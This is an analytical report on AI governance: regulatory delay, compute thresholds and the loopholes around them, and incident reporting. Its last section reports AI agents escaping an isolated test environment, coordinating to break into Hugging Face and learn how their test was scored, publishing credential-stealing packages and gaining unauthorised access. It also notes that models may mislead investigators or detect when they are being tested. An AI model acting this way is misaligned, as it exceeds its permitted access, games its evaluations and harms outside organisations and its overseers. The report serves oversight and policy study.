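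It is also hard to tell whether a government is late in naming an authority because the work is difficult or because its ministers have other priorities. The same doubt applies to the United States' revised policy on screening orders for synthetic DNA, which ran about 15 months late.

### A 13-fold fall in cost each year

In September 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given score on an AI benchmark, a standard test of ability, falls about 13-fold a year. If that rate holds, the cost would fall about 169-fold during a two-year rulemaking. A task that cost $1,000 when officials began drafting the rule would cost about $6 when they finished it.

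The same arithmetic gives a fall of about 38-fold over the EU's average of 17 months, and about 2,700-fold over the 37 months that the AI Act took. The result is less reliable over longer periods, because small changes in the yearly rate compound and nobody knows how long the present rate will last.

The estimate shows that the number of people who can afford a given ability may grow enormously while officials prepare a rule. They may start with five large companies in mind and finish when thousands of small users can do what those companies could do at the start. Rules that rely on high cost to keep the regulated group small will quickly become outdated, and thresholds based on computing power have a similar weakness.

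The estimate measures the price of passing a fixed test, so it does not show that risk grows 169-fold in two years. Many abilities that become cheap are harmless. Someone who wants to make a pathogen still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, which a cheaper model does not supply by itself. Defenders also benefit from lower prices, for example when they search their own software for flaws. The estimate also does not measure how fast the best models gain new abilities, which probably matters more for the most severe risks.

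Some rules also go out of date faster than others. A list of named techniques may be obsolete within months, but a duty to test a product for a named harm before selling it can stay useful even after costs fall sharply. Comparing the length of a rulemaking with the pace of AI in general therefore makes little sense without asking which part of the rule depends on the technology.

### Eleven months to ban nudification apps

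Nudification apps use AI to turn ordinary photographs of people into nude or sexual images. The EU banned them within a year of the scandal that drew lawmakers' attention to the problem.

In late December 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, added an image-editing feature to Grok, the chatbot on the social network X. Users soon made sexualised images of real women and girls. The Paris nonprofit AI Forensics estimated that they made at least 6,700 on 5 and 6 January, according to The Next Web's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes* (2026). Parliament announced in mid-January that it would push for a ban (Eunews, 2026), though the lead members left one out of their first draft, according to Digital Watch's *EU split widens over ban on AI nudification apps*.

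The Council added the ban to its position on 10 March, after France, Spain, Germany and Slovakia threatened to block the Omnibus without it. Two parliamentary committees backed it on 18 March by 101 votes to 9. Negotiators agreed on the final package on 7 May, and companies had until 2 December to comply. The whole process took about 11 months.

The ban moved fast partly because the Omnibus was already before Parliament and had to pass by August, while a separate proposal would have started from the beginning. The harm was also visible and hard to defend, with thousands of images and identifiable victims. A warning about a harm that has not yet happened would have had neither advantage, so the episode is weak evidence that the EU could act as quickly against a new biological or cyber risk.

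Authorities acted faster still under existing powers. Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok. The Commission ordered X to preserve its documents and opened an investigation under the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. xAI restricted the feature under this pressure, although AI Forensics found that users could get around the restrictions. Bennett Moses's point that old law often covers new conduct holds for part of this case. The Commission already considered the images illegal, but it confirmed in March that the AI Act did not ban systems capable of making them.

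On the first day of the EU's ban on AI nudification, nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still available there, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). Lena Schilling, an Austrian member of the European Parliament, compared the ban to "a speed limit without speed cameras." The ten sites had drawn more than 38 million visits worldwide in October. The only one that seemed to be gone was subject to Estonian law.

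One day is too short to judge enforcement, and the Commission had already asked Apple, Google and Meta how they were keeping such tools from spreading. But passing the prohibition seems to have been easier than reaching the people who run the sites. The EU sped up rulemaking without speeding up the checking and enforcement that give a rule effect.

### Emergency rules and the price of speed

American agencies can skip the proposal stage if they have "good cause", such as an emergency. They often do this with an interim final rule, which takes effect before the agency collects comments. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2012 that agencies had issued about 35% of major rules between 2003 and 2010 without first publishing a proposal. In urgent cases the European Commission can also adopt some detailed measures immediately, though these normally last no more than six months.

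Such rules can also be blocked or withdrawn quickly. In November 2021 the US workplace safety agency issued an emergency rule requiring large employers to have their workers vaccinated against COVID-19 or tested weekly. The Supreme Court blocked it ten weeks later, because most justices thought Congress had not authorised so broad a measure. In January 2025 the Commerce Department published an interim rule restricting exports of advanced AI chips and model weights. In May, two days before most of the requirements were due to apply, a new administration announced that it would rescind the rule.

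The vaccination rule failed over legal authority and a change of government ended the export rule, so speed was not the whole cause of either failure. Slow rules fail too, and the Agriculture Department lost its biotechnology rule after 12 years of proposals. A long procedure mainly helps a rule survive challenges to the agency's reasoning, because the agency has had to gather evidence and answer critics. It helps much less when the statute doesn't give the agency the power it claims.

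The Omnibus shows that moving quickly can reduce a law's legitimacy. Rights groups complained that it went from proposal to adoption without the impact assessment that usually accompanies such significant amendments, ComplexDiscovery reports. In March, 569 members of the European Parliament voted for the negotiating position and 23 abstained. In June, 423 voted for the final text and 174 abstained. The two texts differed, so the drop in support may have had little to do with haste.

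Fast drafting can also leave errors in the text, and critics already see a gap in the nudification ban. The ban protects only people whom a viewer can identify, which the digital rights advocate Belén Luna Sanz considers too high a threshold for victims. Lawmakers set this limit to avoid banning artistic and other harmless images. They might have written the same limit with more time, but they would have heard more objections first.

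These drawbacks are easiest to accept when a rule is narrow, temporary and aimed at severe, irreversible harm. For example, an emergency order to stop supplying a dangerous piece of DNA does limited damage if it proves mistaken and expires after six months. A hurried licensing system for a whole industry is much harder to reverse, because firms will have organised their work around it.

### Rules that plan for their own revision

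Another response to the pacing problem is to write rules that officials can update without starting again. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* recommends this as the default. It adds that officials should expect companies and users to react to a rule, for instance by evading it, and should plan how to cope with the harms the rule doesn't prevent.

The AI Act contains several such devices, including the delegated act, by which the Commission changes non-essential parts of a law unless Parliament or the Council objects. The Commission can add uses to the high-risk list this way, but only within eight areas the Act already names, such as employment and law enforcement, and only if they pose at least as much risk as the uses already listed. In 2023 Parliament wanted to let the Commission add whole areas, which would have made the Act more adaptable but moved a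 larger political decision away from elected members. Changes to the list of banned practices still require full legislation.

Officials can also use delegated acts to loosen rules. Under the Omnibus, the Commission may limit some of the AI Act's duties where laws on particular products already give equivalent protection. A flexible law lets officials tighten or loosen rules in response to new information, so its effect on safety depends on who holds that power and what they want.

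The Act also requires the Commission to review the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses every year. The first review was due in August 2025. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU AI Act's first review of bans, high-risk uses expected in fall* that the Commission had postponed it to the autumn because it considered the rules on general-purpose models more urgent. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) is dated 20 May 2026, more than nine months after the original deadline.

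For the review, the Commission examined 3,791 AI incidents reported between January 2024 and May 2025 and selected about 30% for closer study. It concluded that the existing bans did not cover systems that make sexual deepfakes without consent. Negotiators had agreed to ban these systems 13 days earlier. The incident data ended seven months before the Grok scandal, so a report delivered on time, in August 2025, could have warned lawmakers of the gap. They might not have acted on it, since most of the national governments the Commission consulted that spring saw no need to change the list of bans.

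American biosecurity has a longer record of scheduled reviews, but the record is not much better. Since 2002 the law has required two departments to review the list of select agents at least every two years. These are pathogens and toxins that only registered people and facilities may hold. The review that began in March 2020 produced final rules only at the end of 2024. The pandemic probably explains part of that delay, but an up-to-date list of dangerous pathogens matters most during a crisis. In both cases officials who missed the deadline faced no automatic consequence.

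A sunset date, on which a rule or power expires unless lawmakers renew it, attaches a consequence to missing a deadline. The FDA's power to collect drug review fees, for example, lapses every five years unless Congress renews it, and Congress always has. A lapse would hurt both the agency and the companies, so both have strong reasons to finish on time. Sunsets work less well when a lapse does no immediate harm to anyone powerful. In September 2023, Congress let several provisions of the main American statute on preparing for pandemics and biological attacks expire.

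Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, proposes that public bodies such as ministries, courts and regulators review how they govern AI on a fixed cycle, for example every three or six months, and define in advance what would trigger stricter controls. The controls would begin automatically if testers found a specified ability or reports of misuse matched a specified pattern. This would remove the wait for a new decision, but the body would still need the staff and access to notice that a trigger had been met. Xavier has not tested this framework.

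Lawmakers can also word a rule so that its requirements change with the technology. Under the nudification ban, a company whose general image tool could foreseeably make such pictures must have "reasonable and adequate" safeguards, and the preamble ties adequacy to the state of the art. As filters improve, the company must improve its own, even if the law is not amended. But a developer cannot be sure in advance which safeguards a regulator or court will accept, and a startup is less able than Google to bear the consequences of guessing wrong.

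## Thresholds that decide which AI models are covered

An agency with a few dozen evaluators cannot study every AI model to find out whether a law applies to it. The agency needs a trigger, a fact that brings a model or company under the law, preferably one that officials can check easily. Biosecurity rules also use easily checked triggers, such as the list of select agents and the minimum length of DNA order that suppliers screen. For advanced AI models, lawmakers have mostly chosen compute thresholds, which are based on the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) a developer uses to train a model.

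### Why lawmakers chose training compute

A threshold based on dangerous abilities would be more direct than one based on compute. But Belfield (2024) points out in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that developers often learn what a model can do only after they have trained or even released it, and by then someone may have stolen or misused it. Developers do know roughly how much compute they will use before they start training, because they have to reserve the chips.

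Compute also combines a model's size and the amount of its training data in one number. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give an approximation that works for some large language models:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the training compute, P the number of parameters and D the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. A model with 600 million parameters trained on 36 trillion tokens therefore took about 1.3 × 10²³ operations to train. A developer can also estimate compute by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their top speed and the share of that speed they achieved.

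Compute thresholds also spare small firms. Belfield expected that only a few companies could afford to train frontier models, each once or twice a year, and that compliance would cost them little compared with the training. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes a useful threshold as a compromise between what deserves scrutiny and what officials can measure.

Developers can calculate a model's training compute much more easily than anyone else can. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that existing regimes rely on developers' own figures and have no independent technical way to verify them. Epoch AI estimates the compute of many undisclosed models from their benchmark scores, but when it tested this method on models with known compute, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. A compute threshold is therefore easy to apply only if officials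 can trust the developer's figure or see the records behind it.

### The current triggers

The EU has two compute thresholds. The lower one, 10²³ operations, identifies general-purpose models. It comes from the Commission's guidelines, which are not binding, and it has exceptions. For example, a model that only transcribes speech does not count as general-purpose, even if its developer used 10²⁴ operations to train it, because its abilities are too narrow.

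The AI Act itself sets the higher threshold, 10²⁵, above which it presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. The provider can contest this by showing that the model is not among the most advanced, but not by pointing to safeguards against misuse. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

California's SB 53 combines a compute threshold with a revenue test, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). New York's RAISE Act will do the same when it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its sponsors first proposed covering models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million of compute, according to the New York State Senate's bill text. An amendment signed in March 2026 replaced a compute-based definition of a large developer with California's revenue test and cut the maximum penalties by 90%, according to Morrison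 Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

| Rule | Trigger | Main legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose model | More than 10²³ operations, and the model can generate text, speech, or images or video from text | Keep technical documentation, inform firms that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and summarise the training data publicly |
| EU, systemic risk | More than 10²⁵ operations in total | Also notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and secure it against theft |
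| California, frontier developer | More than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning | Publish a report with each new model and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| California, large frontier developer | The same, plus revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting affiliates | Also publish and follow a safety framework, publish summaries of risk assessments and regularly report risks from internal use to the state |
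| New York, from 2027 | The same 10²⁶ and $500 million tests | Similar duties, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |

In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The threshold was lower, at 10²³ operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

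### How a threshold decays

*The Closing Window* (2026) gives two conditions for a training threshold to work. Advanced models must need large computer clusters that someone monitors, and models below the threshold must not be dangerous. Better training methods undermine the second condition because they let developers reach the same ability with less compute.

If the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of k each year, a capability that initially took C operations takes C ÷ kᵗ operations after t years. If C is 10²⁵, the EU's higher threshold, and k is 3, the capability takes 10²⁵ ÷ 9, or about 1.1 × 10²⁴, operations after two years. A developer could then reproduce it with a ninth of the threshold compute.

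k is uncertain. Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, which makes k about 2.8. At that rate, the compute needed falls eightfold in two years, to about 1.3 × 10²⁴. Their range of five to 14 months per halving gives 3.6 × 10²³ to 3 × 10²⁴. Their data ended in 2023 and measured how well models predict text, so the present rate may differ, and the compute needed for a dangerous skill may fall at a different rate. Epoch AI's more recent figure, a 13-fold yearly fall in the cost of a benchmark score, measures the price of using models rather than the compute for training them, so it is not an estimate of k.

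EU negotiators agreed the AI Act in December 2023. If k, the factor by which the computation needed for a given capability falls each year, has been about 3 since then, a capability that took 10²⁵ operations at the time would take about 3.7 × 10²³ in December 2026. The Commission would have had to lower the threshold 27-fold to keep covering models with that capability. The Act requires the Commission to adjust the threshold by delegated act when necessary. The European Commission's *Article 51* page, which gives the law as it stood in July 2026, still lists 10²⁵.

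### Ways to stay below the line

A developer can also get more ability from a model than its counted training compute suggests, for example through distillation, which means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. Under the Commission's guidelines, the smaller model's total includes the compute used to generate private training data but not the compute used to train the larger model. The smaller model could therefore fall well below 10²⁵ while gaining much of the ability of a model trained with far more than that. The first draft of New York's bill included distillation in its definition of a frontier model to close this gap.

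When a company fine-tunes someone else's model, regulators have to decide whose model the result is. The Commission treats the company as a new provider only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is 10²⁵. The Commission accepts that few modifications are currently that large, so almost all startups that fine-tune are free of the provider's duties. This is sensible for a firm teaching a model to answer questions about insurance, but riskier when someone removes the model's safeguards, since that can take very little compute.

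California's wording could produce the opposite result. It counts the compute used for the original training run together with the compute used for any later changes that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model." Read literally, this might make a startup a frontier developer if it slightly altered a downloaded model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The startup would still avoid the heavier duties unless its revenue passed $500 million, which is one advantage of combining compute and revenue tests.

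None of these thresholds counts the compute used to run a model after training. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, calls this the clearest loophole in the literature. A user can let a model reason for longer, or have it attempt a problem hundreds of times and keep the best answer. Ansari suggests, as an illustration rather than a measurement, that an ability requiring 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers in one pass might require only 10²⁴ in a model used this way. Tools that let a model browse, run programs and remember earlier work can add more abilities. The extra computation costs money with each use, which deters some users, whereas a distilled model stays cheap to run.

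Developers might also spread a large training run over many small clusters. The compute would still count towards the legal total, but officials looking for large clusters might never notice the run. *The Closing Window* suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or lowering the size at which monitoring starts, which would make the monitoring more intrusive.

### When the line covers too many models

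A fixed threshold can also cover too many models, because developers keep using more compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* estimates that the compute used for frontier training doubles about every six months. At that rate, the largest training runs grow 16-fold in two years, and a threshold that lawmakers set to cover only exceptional models begins to cover ordinary ones.

By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly disclosed models at or above 10²⁵ operations, and another 22 that it thought were probably below but could not rule out. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, was at about twice that threshold, and xAI's Grok-3 was at 46 times. Only Grok-3 and, more speculatively, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 had estimates above the American states' threshold of 10²⁶, though Epoch AI had no estimate for eight of the 33. These counts have surely grown since. *Trends in Frontier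 AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10²⁵ by the end of 2028. If the AI Office's evaluation unit still had 36 people, that would be roughly three to nine models per person.

The EU's lower threshold of 10²³ covers some very small models. The 600-million-parameter model in the worked example above exceeds it, while another in the Commission's guidelines, with 3.8 billion parameters, falls below it because its developer trained it on less text. The duties at this level are mostly paperwork, and many open-source developers are exempt from part of it, so including too many models imposes only a modest burden.

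At the higher threshold, correcting one error makes the other worse. The Commission would have to raise the number as training runs grow if it wanted to cover only the most advanced models, but lower it if it wanted to keep covering a particular dangerous ability that came to require less computing power. EU law is closer to the first aim, since the Commission's guidelines define high-impact capabilities by comparison with the best current models. A model that could help someone make a pathogen might therefore leave the category once newer models overtook it, even though it was as dangerous as before. California's legislators saw a similar problem and acknowledged in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in future and may need another law.

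### Other triggers

Lawmakers could use other criteria to decide which models to cover, but criteria that track danger more closely tend to require more expertise from the agency.

| Trigger | Accuracy | Expertise the agency needs |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Rough, and worse as methods improve | Little, if the developer's figure is reliable |
| Capability tests | Potentially the best, for abilities that testers know how to measure | Specialists in AI and in each danger, plus access to the model |
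| Company revenue | Shows who can afford to comply, but says little about danger | Ordinary accounting |
| Intended use | Good for products with one job, poor for general-purpose agents and deliberate misuse | Knowledge of the sector |
| Designation by the regulator | Good if officials notice the right models | Technical and legal staff for each decision |

Capability tests would avoid the decay of compute thresholds, because a model with a dangerous ability would be covered however little compute it took. But someone has to choose the abilities, build the tests and decide what score is too high. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which defends compute thresholds, objects that tests miss dangers nobody has thought of. The Commission considers it infeasible to list everything a general-purpose model must be able to do, though it says it may use benchmarks later. In California,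 compute and revenue determine which developers must write a safety framework, and each developer then defines the capability levels at which it will act. This requires few public experts but leaves an important judgment to the firm that wants to release the model.

Revenue is the easiest threshold to check, and a company cannot avoid it by training more efficiently. California's test uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a fast-growing developer may have a frontier model for months before the heavier duties begin. A laboratory with billions in investment but no revenue would escape those duties. Both California and New York apply the revenue test only to developers that already meet the compute threshold, so it cannot cover a high-revenue company whose efficient model stays below 10²⁶ operations.

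Use-based rules cover AI systems according to their purpose. The AI Act's high-risk category is an example, since it depends on the product a system belongs to or the use its provider intends, as Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt explain in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026). An official who knows about schools can judge a program that marks exams without knowing how its developer trained it. The approach is weaker for AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision and may do office work one day and handle someone's finances the next. It also does little about terrorism or fraud, because providers don't list these as intended uses.

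Designation lets officials judge models individually. The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, and the provider can ask for a reassessment after six months. Designation could catch a distilled or unusually efficient model that the threshold misses. But the Commission first has to learn that the model exists, then show that its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. An understaffed agency can do this for only a few models at a time.

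### Compute as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds accept most of these faults, but reply that compute is only a first filter for finding models that deserve a closer look, and that tests and monitoring after release should follow. Ansari, who criticises relying on thresholds alone, agrees that they are still useful as a first filter. Belfield supports indexing regulation to compute, but thinks the case for it would be much weaker if better algorithms or distributed training let developers build frontier models without enormous data centres.

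This reply works well against the complaint that thresholds cover too many models. In the EU, a provider can show that its model is not among the most advanced, and a false alarm takes up some paperwork and officials' time. The reply works less well for dangerous models below the threshold, because nobody has a reason to look at a model that the filter does not flag. The Commission can still designate such a model, but SB 53 gives Californian officials no similar power, and only the legislature can change the threshold. The state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and must consider whether outsiders could verify them.

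## What governments can learn about AI companies

Even when a law covers a company, officials still have to find out what its models can do, how the company uses them and what has gone wrong. Nearly all of this information starts inside the company. It can reach a government by seven main routes, and on most of them the company has a lot of influence over what officials see or when.

| Route | Who controls the content | Who controls the timing |
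|---|---|---|
| Published safety documents | The company, above any legal minimum | The company, usually when it releases a model |
| Mandatory incident reports | Lawmakers list the kinds of incident, but the company judges whether an event qualifies | Lawmakers set a deadline, which usually starts when the company learns of the event |
| Formal requests | The regulator writes the questions and the company writes the answers | The regulator |
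| Model access and testing | The regulator in the EU; the company and the government jointly in the US | The regulator in the EU; mainly the company in the US |
| Whistleblowers | The employee, who may know only part of the story | The employee |
| Outside evaluators | The company, through its terms of access | The company and the evaluator |
| The press | Sources and editors | The news outlet |

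### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and datasets for download. OpenAI had meant to confine the agents to an isolated environment. Hugging Face announced the attack first, disclosing on 16 July that it had detected a significant breach by an autonomous AI agent. The public did not learn whose agents were responsible until 21 July, when OpenAI revealed that they ran on its models, as Arnold and Llerena (2026) recount in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*.

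OpenAI also reported the incident to the EU AI Office, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, but the date of that report does not seem to be public. Brando Benifei, one of the members who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. His complaint appears in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese outlet Yicai. Both accounts could be true if OpenAI published its post before filing the report. It is also unclear when American officials first knew, or whether any knew before the public did.

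In July, no government could demand much information from OpenAI about the break-in. The EU's AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August, 12 days after OpenAI's statement, although the duty to report serious incidents already applied. CAISI, the American testing centre, worked with OpenAI by agreement and could not compel it to answer questions. American states could require a report only if the break-in met their definition of a critical safety incident, which was doubtful.

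### Safety documents and incident reports

Companies usually publish a safety document when they release a frontier model, describing the tests they ran and the risks they found. California and the EU require some of this disclosure, but the company chooses most of the tests and writes the document. Tech Policy Press' *The EU's Real AI Leverage* argues that test results, technical documents and incident reports are more useful together than separately. For example, if a company writes that its test environment is secure and later reports that an agent escaped from it, a regulator who has both documents can ask why the first one was wrong.

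Few governments require incident reports. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that only China and the EU had adopted such a requirement for general-purpose AI by July 2025. California, New York and Illinois have since passed their own. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

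The three American states use the same four categories of critical safety incident, and three of the categories require actual harm. In California, a company need not report the theft of a frontier model's weights or a loss of control over the model unless someone dies or is injured. Another category requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena conclude that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report the break-in under any of the three laws. They also object that a company may have to investigate before it knows whether its model was deceptive, although reports are meant to prompt such investigations.

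A report that does qualify contains very little information. Under California's SB 53, a developer must state when the incident happened, why the law covers it and whether the company was using the model internally, and must describe the incident briefly in plain language. LawAI notes that the law gives the emergency office that receives the report no power to require a follow-up.

The EU's definition is broader but fits models badly. The AI Act counts an incident as serious if it leads directly or indirectly to death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Lawmakers wrote this list for AI systems with a particular use and didn't adapt it when they added rules for the models those systems are built on. LawAI thinks only harm to property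 could plausibly describe the Hugging Face case, though "property" seems to mean physical objects.

The Commission has tried to close this gap by interpretation. Its guidelines and the Code of Practice that OpenAI and most other large developers have signed both treat a serious cybersecurity breach as a serious incident, but neither is binding. Under the Code, a signatory generally has five days to make a first report after learning that its model was involved in such a breach.

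OpenAI's record shows how much say a company has over which incidents it reports. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in. It also filed a report after its agents took over a German wiki, although The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* found no theft and no measurable harm. In May 2026, its agents flooded RubyGems, a public software registry, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI filed no formal report about that incident, a Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The RubyGems incident was arguably worse than the one on the wiki, so OpenAI does not seem to have chosen which incidents to report by their severity.

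LawAI proposes replacing such judgments with a list of events that anyone can recognise. A developer in California would have to report near misses, stolen weights, a model that circumvents its developer's controls or an autonomous cyberattack, whether or not anyone was hurt. California's governor has already ordered state officials to recommend a wider definition of reportable incidents. The main difficulty is that a company that reports more may attract more scrutiny than a secretive rival. Aviation regulators deal with this by waiving some penalties for people who report, and LawAI suggests the AI Office could adopt a milder version by treating companies that report every incident as acting in good faith.

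### The AI Office's powers and first requests

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents and information from providers of general-purpose models under Article 91 of the AI Act. It can also evaluate the models themselves under Article 92, and can request access to them, including their source code, to do so. Article 93 lets the Commission order corrective measures, up to restricting a model or removing it from the EU market. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

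The Office first used these powers on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers. Mätzler writes that the letters were titled "Simple request for information" but were less simple than that suggests. Providers of models with systemic risk were also asked about their duties to test models, reduce risks, report incidents and keep the models secure.

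On 1 September, the European Commission confirmed that it had sent requests for information to more than 30 AI providers, according to *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026). Some questions were about the safety of the most advanced models. Others were about copyright and transparency, and went especially to companies that had stayed out of the AI Office's voluntary talks or had not published the required summary of their training data. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, confirmed the requests to Euractiv but did not name the companies (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

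In October, Virkkunen said that the Office had asked about security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, connects these questions to the Hugging Face break-in and to an incident in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered documents, but the Office had judged them insufficient. It is unclear whether these requests belonged to the August batch or came later. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers the incidents.

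A formal request lets the regulator set the questions and the deadline instead of relying on what a company chooses to publish, but the company still writes the answers. The AI Office can fine a company for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information only if the Office can tell that something is wrong. For that it needs a second source, such as its own tests or a company employee. An evaluation team of a few dozen people can check only a small share of what 30 companies send.

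The Office also has less power over older models. Companies have until 2 August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply, according to Tech Policy Press' *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*. For newer models, the Commission says it will focus on whether signatories follow the Code. Meta declined to sign it and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so each has to demonstrate compliance in some other way for the parts it did not sign.

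### Voluntary testing in the United States

In May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it test their models before and after release. The agreements built on earlier partnerships, which began with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024 and which CAISI had renegotiated to fit the Trump administration's priorities. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with weaker safeguards or none, so that testers can measure a dangerous ability itself rather than how well the model refuses.

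This access is good, and European officials who read documents may well learn less, but it depends on the company's consent. A company breaks no law if it declines to hand over a model or hands it over shortly before release.

The White House's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, added a second voluntary scheme, a four-step process limited to models with advanced hacking abilities.

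1. Security agencies and NIST build a classified test of those abilities.
2. The director of the NSA uses it to decide which models are "covered frontier models".
3. Developers who take part give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before other outsiders get them.
4. The government and the developer choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who receive the model early so that they can strengthen their defences.

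A draft of the order had asked for 90 days of government access rather than 30, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access*. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026), citing an unnamed source, credits David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, with winning the shorter period and keeping the scheme voluntary when others wanted it compulsory. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, supported the order but said he would go further, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026). His bill with the Democrat Richard Blumenthal would make reporting and monitoring mandatory and set up an evaluation programme in the Energy Department.

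The public cannot see how the scheme works. According to Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026), the White House said it had finished the testing framework by its 1 August deadline but would not disclose the contents, who had read it or when companies would begin to use it. It had still not released the document on 10 September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In October, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) still described the assessments and the choice of trusted partners as internal government processes, which suggests that the White House had published nothing by then.

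Some secrecy is sensible, since developers could train a model to do well on a public test. But the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and no outsider can catch a mistake. The Federation of American Scientists recommends that federally funded research centres, which have secure facilities and take no money from AI developers, assess the standard. It also recommends that NIST publish the criteria for trusted partners. Both changes would leave the tests classified.

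Neither the European nor the American kind of access guarantees an accurate picture of a model, because recent models often suspect they are being tested, as the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026.

### Outside evaluators, employees and reporters

The most detailed public account of the Hugging Face break-in came from nonprofit researchers. OpenAI invited two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research to examine what its agents had done. They spent six days at OpenAI between late July and mid-August. They published the results in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) on 26 August, two days after the AI Office sent its first requests.

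The investigators found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart were communicating with one another, and that about 700 joined the attack. In July, Arnold and Llerena wrote that the agents had wanted the answers to their test, but the investigators later concluded that the agents' main aim was to learn how the test was scored. A regulator would need to know this to judge which safeguards failed, but could not have learned it from the short, plain description that California requires.

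OpenAI chose the dates that the investigators could examine and could remove any non-public information from their report. The investigators wrote that nothing important to their conclusions was missing, except where they noted otherwise. They could not examine earlier incidents during training, the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own computers, or how OpenAI investigated and fixed the problem. Arnold and Llerena list several questions about OpenAI's response among those regulators most need answered, such as how long the company took to notice the problem.

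Independence was a difficulty in other ways too. The investigators took no payment but used roughly $400,000 of free computing credit from OpenAI. Because there was so much material, they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model involved in the attack, to read it, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. They also said they worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators again, and that this had affected some drafting and redaction decisions but not their main conclusions. A government investigator with a legal right of entry would have less reason to worry about future invitations.

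METR has since called for much deeper access in such cases. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. LawAI wants California to be able to compel records and testimony, hire outside experts to examine the systems and publish the findings. California sued OpenAI over the break-in in November 2026, and the case may slowly bring out some internal documents.

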